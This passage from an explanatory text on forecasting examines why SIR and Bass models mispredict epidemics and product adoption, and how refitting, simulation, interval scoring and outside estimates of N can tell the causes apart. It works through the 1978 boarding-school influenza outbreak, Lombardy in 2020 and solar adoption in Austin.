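The same observation can correct parameters that nobody observes. A common method is to run many copies of the model with different values of β and N. Copies with a high β tend to predict more active people, so a count below the prediction is evidence that β is lower than expected. If β was 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and its correlation with the predicted count was 0.6, the update lowers it to about 0.38.

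Early on, N hardly affects the predicted number. Suppose the estimate of N is 10,000 with a standard deviation of 5,000, and its correlation with the predicted number is only 0.02. The same update changes the estimate to 9,920 and leaves its uncertainty practically unchanged. Data assimilation keeps a short-term forecast close to the data, but it can't improve the estimate of N when the observations contain no information about it.

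Updating the estimate of β as data arrive works better if the model allows β to change. If the forecaster assumes that β is constant, the estimate becomes so certain after a few weeks that new data barely change it, and the forecast responds slowly when people start staying at home. Forecasters usually prevent this by adding a little uncertainty to β before each update. Adding too little makes the model lag behind real changes, while adding too much makes it follow every reporting delay. Keeling and Dyson faced a similar choice when they let their behaviour parameter change by no more than 0.2 a week.

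With frequent data, a well-tuned model could have detected the slowdown of 13 December within days, which would have improved its forecasts for the following week. But on 12 December it would still have projected the old growth rate.

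## What evidence separates the explanations

The size of a forecast error seldom shows what caused it. If a forecast levels off too early, the forecaster may have used a biased estimator, had too little data, ignored local spread or mistaken a fall in β for saturation. These explanations imply that different changes would have improved the forecast, and a forecaster can test those changes.

### Where the explanations disagree

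If the estimator is at fault, a better one should produce better forecasts from the same data. This explanation is less likely if every reasonable estimator gives the same wrong ceiling, or if the errors are already close to the smallest the data allow.

If early data hold too little information, more data from the same outbreak should help. Estimates from successive dates should scatter widely at first and then settle. Estimates that keep moving in one direction long after the data should have been sufficient are evidence against this view. Northeastern University reports that Scarpino and a colleague analysed 25 years of data on ten infectious diseases, and that the diseases became harder to predict as they added data from earlier outbreaks, because people's behaviour, virus strains and vaccines differ from one outbreak to the next. That supports the view that the process itself changes,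 but it is little evidence about whether a few more weeks of data on one outbreak would help.

Uneven contacts and a later change in β are harder to tell apart, because both can slow growth while most people are still susceptible. Comparing when growth slows in different places can help. With local spread, growth slows later in districts that the disease reaches later, whereas a national lockdown slows growth everywhere at about the same time. The simultaneous fall in Omicron's growth advantage in all seven English regions is therefore hard to explain by local spread. Contact surveys can also help, because people who have become more careful meet fewer others, whereas local spread can slow growth without changing the number of contacts.

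If the model itself is wrong, its errors should form a pattern. *Dynamic Bayesian Influenza Forecasting in the United States with Hierarchical Discrepancy* (2017) found that even the best-fitting SIR curve could not reproduce a drop in reported illness that reliably occurred between the same two weeks of the American flu season. A better estimate of β or N can't remove such an error, so the paper added a term to the model for errors that recur in the same week every year. But a more complicated model is an improvement only if it also forecasts new data better.

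### Re-estimating as the window grows

The simplest test is to refit the model each time new data arrive and see how the estimates change. The estimates in the table come from the earlier two-point method, which matches a logistic model to the growth rates halfway through the window and at its end. The three hypothetical series have no noise. In the third, ten people start the spread, and β falls from 0.2 to 0.1 per week just after week 20.

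| Weeks of data | Ceiling if rates are constant and N = 10,000 | Ceiling if spread is local and the total is 10t² | Ceiling if β halves and N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 1,750 | 1,000,000 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 30 | 10,000 | 15,750 | about 2,800 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 43,750 | 1,000,000 |

With local spread, the estimated ceiling rises as long as the spread continues. After a sudden fall in β, the estimate drops sharply, then recovers once both growth rates are measured after the change. A least-squares fit to the whole series would recover more slowly because it would still include the older data. With constant rates, the estimate stays constant, but only because these data are perfect.

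In practice, local spread, a gradual fall in β and a biased estimator can all produce the same steady rise in the estimates. *Predictability* (2020), which fitted an SIR-type model to the first COVID-19 wave in Spain, found that adding data sometimes made the forecasts more uncertain. One week of poor forecasts is therefore weak evidence that the process has changed.

### Simulating from a known truth

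To find out whether estimation error alone could explain a failure, a forecaster can create epidemics in which the model is correct by construction:

1. Fit the model to the real data in the window.
2. Use the fitted values to simulate several hundred epidemics with realistic noise.
3. Fit the model to the same early part of each simulated series, and forecast the rest.
4. Compare the real forecast error with the simulated ones.

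Suppose the real forecast was 40% too low. If a fifth of the simulated forecasts were at least that far off, the error can be explained without a wrong model or a later change in the process. If only one in 500 was, the model is wrong, the process changed, or the simulations had too little noise. Trying other estimators on the simulated series, where the right answer is known, shows whether a better method would have helped.

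Any mistake in the original fit carries over to the simulations, which weakens this test. If the fitted N is far too low, the simulated epidemics are closer to saturation than the real one was, which makes them easier to forecast. The forecaster should therefore repeat the test with several values of N that fit the real data about equally well.

One outcome is also limited evidence because chance affects how an epidemic ends. Krapivsky and Redner (2023) found in *Epidemic Forecast Follies* that epidemics with identical starting points can end very differently. Chance matters most when R0 is close to 1. When R0 is exactly 1, the average number of people infected grows only as the cube root of the population, so it is on the order of a hundred in a population of a million.

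### Fixing N from outside

The forecaster can also repeat the forecast with a value of N from an antibody survey, a market study or an earlier outbreak. If most of the error disappears, not knowing N was the main problem, as it seems to have been in Baek and colleagues' flu test. If the error remains, it has another cause. Chandrasekhar and colleagues gave the model the true N, and their forecasts still failed.

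The value must come from information that was available on the forecast date, not from the finished series.

### Comparing with a simple forecast

A percentage error means little without a benchmark. For a short-term forecast, the benchmark could repeat last week's count or continue the growth rate of the past two weeks. If an SIR model is no more accurate than the benchmark, its equations add nothing useful at that horizon, however well it fits past data.

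*The role of influenza in the epidemiology of pneumonia* fitted a model to New York City data and used it to predict pneumonia in four other cities from their population sizes and influenza counts. In three cities, the model explained 85%, 80% and 48% of the variation and beat a simpler null model. In Los Angeles, it did worse than both the null model and a constant prediction of the city's average, because it overestimated an unusually low winter peak in 1920. Because the model used each city's actual influenza counts, this tested whether it worked in other places, not whether it could forecast.

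### Checking forecast intervals

If a forecaster's 90% intervals are accurate, about nine in ten outcomes should fall inside them. With 20 independent forecasts, there is only about a 1% chance that 14 or fewer would, so a record that poor is good evidence that the intervals are too narrow. If nearly all the misses are above the intervals, the forecasts are also biased low. If the misses are split about equally between above and below, the forecaster has probably just underestimated the uncertainty.

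Coverage alone would reward a forecaster for giving absurdly wide intervals. The interval score corrects for this by adding a penalty to the width. For an interval from L to U that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, it is

$$(U - L) + \frac{2}{\alpha} \times (\text{distance of the outcome outside the interval}) ,$$

and lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% interval of 4,000 to 16,000 users, and another gives 7,000 to 9,000. If the total turns out to be 8,500, their scores are 12,000 and 2,000, so the narrow interval wins. If it is 10,000, the second score rises to 22,000, and the wide interval wins.

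Simulated data can show why forecast intervals are too narrow. If the intervals miss too often on data simulated from the model, the method of calculating them is wrong. If they miss too often only on real data, the model or its assumed noise is wrong, or the process has changed.

### Why one split of the series is not enough

The forecast for the hypothetical product in the first section was 17% too high in week 12, only 1% off in week 19, and 41% too low in week 30. If someone had checked it only in week 19, it would have looked very accurate.

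The last date of the data used for fitting matters just as much. The same SIR model can look useless if that date falls just before the peak and impressive if it falls just after, as the Belgian hospital forecasts showed. A proper evaluation therefore repeats the forecast from many successive dates. On each date, the forecaster fits the model only to the data published by then, forecasts a fixed number of weeks ahead and records the errors. The forecaster should average these errors separately for growth, peak and decline, because good forecasts of an easy decline can otherwise hide bad ones before the peak.

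The test should use the data as they stood when the forecast was made, because health authorities often revise recent counts. The forecaster also has to choose the model before the test starts. A forecaster who tries thirty models on the test period and reports the best one has used that period for fitting, even if they estimated no parameters from it.

Successive forecasts of one epidemic share most of their data and often miss the same turning point, so twenty of them provide much less evidence than twenty independent tests. Testing forecasts across several outbreaks or products provides stronger evidence.

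### The boarding-school outbreak of 1978

In January 1978, influenza spread through an English boarding school with 763 boys. The published record shows that 512 boys fell ill and gives the numbers confined to bed and convalescing each day for two weeks. Many textbooks use the outbreak to illustrate the SIR model, although the model fits it rather badly. The estimate of R0 also depends heavily on the choice of model. *Efficient data augmentation for fitting stochastic epidemic models to prevalence data* (2016) cites earlier estimates of about 3.7 from an SIR model and 35.9 from an SEIR model, which adds a stage for people who are infected but not yet infectious.

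Avilov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The 1978 English boarding school influenza outbreak*, built a more detailed model with delay differential equations, in which the rate of change depends on past values as well as current ones. Boys spent a fixed time in the infectious stage before going to bed, and about two-thirds became infectious immediately after infection. The model had eight estimated parameters and fitted extremely well:

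| Model | Typical error in the number of boys in bed | Total infected (actual total: 512) |
|---|---|---|
| SIR, nobody immune at the start | 12.3 | nearly all 763 |
| SIR, some boys immune at the start | 16.5 | about right |
| Delay model | 3.4 | 512 |

The match on the total is less impressive because Avilov and colleagues made the total one of the targets of the fit. They also capped the number of boys who were immune at the start at 251, exactly the number who never fell ill. A forecaster in the first week would not have known the total or how many boys would stay well. When the researchers fitted a simplified version to data on the whole outbreak, estimating the number of susceptible boys without using the total as a target, it put the total at 574, with a wide 95% interval of 453 to 719.

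Tverskoi and Rempala (2025), in *Model fit vs. predictive reliability*, then tested how well a delay model of the outbreak, almost certainly this one, could forecast. They found that its estimates, especially of R0, were highly sensitive to the size of the dataset, and that it predicted poorly early in the epidemic. They proposed a simpler SIR model with random infections and recoveries. It fitted the complete data slightly worse, but its forecasts were more stable and reliable.

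This is good evidence that the extra detail harmed the forecasts. It also shows that a failed forecast is not always a reason to replace an SIR model, since the classic model gave better forecasts here. But the evidence comes from one small outbreak, and the daily counts mostly show how the boys recovered, because nearly all the infections happened within a few days.

The better forecasts also don't show that the boys mixed homogeneously. Most lived in houses of about 60. *EpidemIQs* (2025), a system of AI agents that builds epidemic models, needed a network of dormitories to reproduce the late peak. Avilov and colleagues acknowledge that some of their "immune" boys may have lived in houses where the disease ran out of people to infect. Distinguishing between these explanations would take more than two weeks of totals for the whole school, such as data on infections in each house.

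### Lombardy in the spring of 2020

Paggi (2020), in *Simulation of Covid-19 epidemic evolution*, tested an SIR-type model by refitting it every day. The model added groups for deaths and for people infected without symptoms, and had five constant parameters. Paggi fitted these parameters to the recorded numbers of infected, recovered and dead people using particle swarm optimisation, in which 1,000 sets of parameters move around the range of possible values and are drawn towards the best fits found so far.

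The model, fitted to data up to 12 April, followed the infections closely in six Italian regions. Paggi then fitted it to the first 20 days of data from Lombardy, the first 21, and so on up to 49, and each time forecast the epidemic up to day 150. The forecasts varied widely. Adding days of data kept raising the predicted final number of recovered and dead people, though more slowly after day 42. Paggi concluded that the model could describe the epidemic so far but that its long-range forecasts were not yet reliable.

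Paggi thought the slower rise after day 42 might mean that the number of infected people was nearing its peak, and that the forecasts would then converge. A follow-up, *An Analysis of the Italian Lockdown in Retrospective Using Particle Swarm Optimization* (2020), shows that Lombardy had not reached that peak on day 67. Estimates that seem to be converging can therefore still be inaccurate.

An incomplete search probably did not cause the drift, because a larger swarm and more rounds made no difference. A shortage of information may have caused it. Paggi set the number of susceptible people to the region's whole population but estimated the share of infections that had symptoms and entered the records, so the maximum number of recorded cases was still unknown.

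Lockdowns are at least as plausible an explanation. The government closed off eleven towns around 21 February and the whole region on 8 March, but the model kept β constant. It could therefore fit slower growth mainly through a shortage of susceptible people, which puts a low ceiling on total cases that has to be raised as cases continue. According to the follow-up, growth slowed after days 18 and 34, each about three weeks after a lockdown. The second date is fairly persuasive evidence, but the first is weaker because that lockdown covered only a small part of the region. In the follow-up, Paggi let the parameters change with the lockdowns and estimated that about 10% of the population had been susceptible at the start.

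Refitting alone can't show which cause mattered most, because Paggi compared the forecasts only with one another, not with simulated epidemics or the final outcome. If simulated epidemics with constant parameters produced the same upward drift, estimation error would be enough to explain it. If they didn't, the lockdowns or local spread would be more likely causes, and data from individual provinces could help distinguish them.

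(The paper also seems to print one formula upside down. If 10% of infections had symptoms, it would start the epidemic with one symptom-free person for every nine with symptoms, instead of the reverse. If the code has the same mistake, it may have affected the early fits.)

### Solar panels in Austin

*Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* compared several models of solar adoption in Austin, Texas. Each model used 33 quarters of data, from 2004 to early 2012, to forecast the number of new adopters in each of the next five quarters.

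In the preferred model, each household compares the cost of installing panels now with the savings on its electricity bills, counts the systems within a mile, and considers whether waiting would be better. The Bass model uses only the total number of adopters per quarter.

| Model | Average error (adopters per quarter) | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Household model | 32 | 15.6% |
| Statistical model of each household's chance of adopting | 41 | 21.8% |
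| Household model, households expect no more neighbours to adopt | 48 | 26.4% |
| Household model, households ignore the future | 78 | 43.4% |
| Household model, no influence from neighbours | 86 | 38.4% |
| Bass model | 106 | 47.2% |
| Household model, each extra neighbour matters less (logarithmic) | 107 | 54.7% |

The Bass forecast was probably much too low. If N was the 42,384 households that the paper counts as potential adopters, the published coefficients imply about 105 new adopters per quarter during the test. In that case, an average error of 106 means that actual adoption was about twice the forecast. The same coefficients put the peak in adoption 24 years after the start, so the data used to fit the model covered only about the first third of that period.

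The model in the last row of the table has the same households, costs and savings, but its error is as large as the Bass model's. Modelling individual decisions was therefore not enough to produce a good forecast. The assumption that every extra neighbour has the same effect was also crucial, and it was chosen because it gave the smallest error in the five test quarters.

The paper also used those quarters to choose among 30 versions that differed in how they grouped households, how far away neighbours could be and whether households had different attitudes. This choice matters less, since all the versions with equal neighbour effects had average errors between 31 and 52, well below the Bass model's 106. But the 15.6% is still probably too optimistic for the next forecast.

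The comparison lacked a simple extrapolation, which is a more serious gap. The household model's forecasts assumed that the number of systems near each household would keep growing at its past rate, which averaged 7% a quarter. Some of the model's success may come from that assumption, and comparing the model with a plain exponential forecast of new adopters would have shown how much.

The paper re-estimated the household model with 26 to 36 quarters of data and describes the estimates as broadly stable. But over those ten quarters, the estimated influence of one nearby system fell by about 80% for urban and suburban households, much like the falling imitation coefficients in the older marketing studies. The paper attributes the fall to lower costs, which explained a growing share of adoption. It reports forecast errors for only one of these windows, so its results don't show whether the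 household model would also have outperformed the alternatives in 2010 or 2011.

The actual number of installations at the end of 2017 was about 7% below a simulated total. This comparison can't replace a test of the model's forecast, because the simulation used the rebate programme that the paper found best for adoption, not the one that Austin ran.

The comparison is good evidence that information on prices, rebates and neighbours can improve a forecast. It can't show why the Bass model failed, because the household model differs from it in several ways. Giving the Bass model an outside estimate of N, and then adding prices, would show how much each contributes.

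### Matching failures to causes

| What the forecaster sees | Possible causes | Test that tells them apart |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast overshoots | β fell after the window; spread is local and the assumed N is very large; luck early on made growth look too fast | Compare the dates on which growth slowed in different places. If it slowed everywhere at once, suspect a fall in β. If each place slowed some time after its own first cases, suspect local spread. Simulate from the fitted model to see how often luck causes an error this large. |
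| The forecast levels off early, and the estimated ceiling rises with each refit | Biased estimator; too little information; local spread; a gradual fall in β | Refit simulated series with a known N. If their ceilings rise in the same way, estimation error is enough, and trying other estimators shows whether a better method would help. If they don't, compare places and contact surveys. |
| The final reach is too low, although the forecast was accurate for a long time | N grew, for example through a new market or more testing; β rose; people became susceptible again | Estimate N again from a new survey, and check for changes in the recorded share. Look for repeat infections or repeat adopters. |
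| The forecast is first too high and then too low | N is too low and β too high; spread is local | Fix N from outside. If the error largely disappears, N was the problem. If it remains, check whether growth rate multiplied by time stays constant. |
| Estimates jump up and down between dates | Too little information; too many parameters; revised data | Repeat the forecasts with fewer parameters, and with the data as first published. Compare the scatter with that in simulated series. |
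| Outcomes fall outside the intervals too often | The intervals ignore uncertainty about N; the noise or the model is wrong; the process changed | Check coverage on data simulated from the model. If it is poor there too, the interval method is at fault. |
| The model fits closely but forecasts worse than a simple extrapolation | Too many parameters; wrong mechanism; a change after the window | Compare simpler and more complex versions from many successive dates. If the simpler ones forecast better throughout, blame the extra parameters. If all of them fail from the same date, look for a change. |
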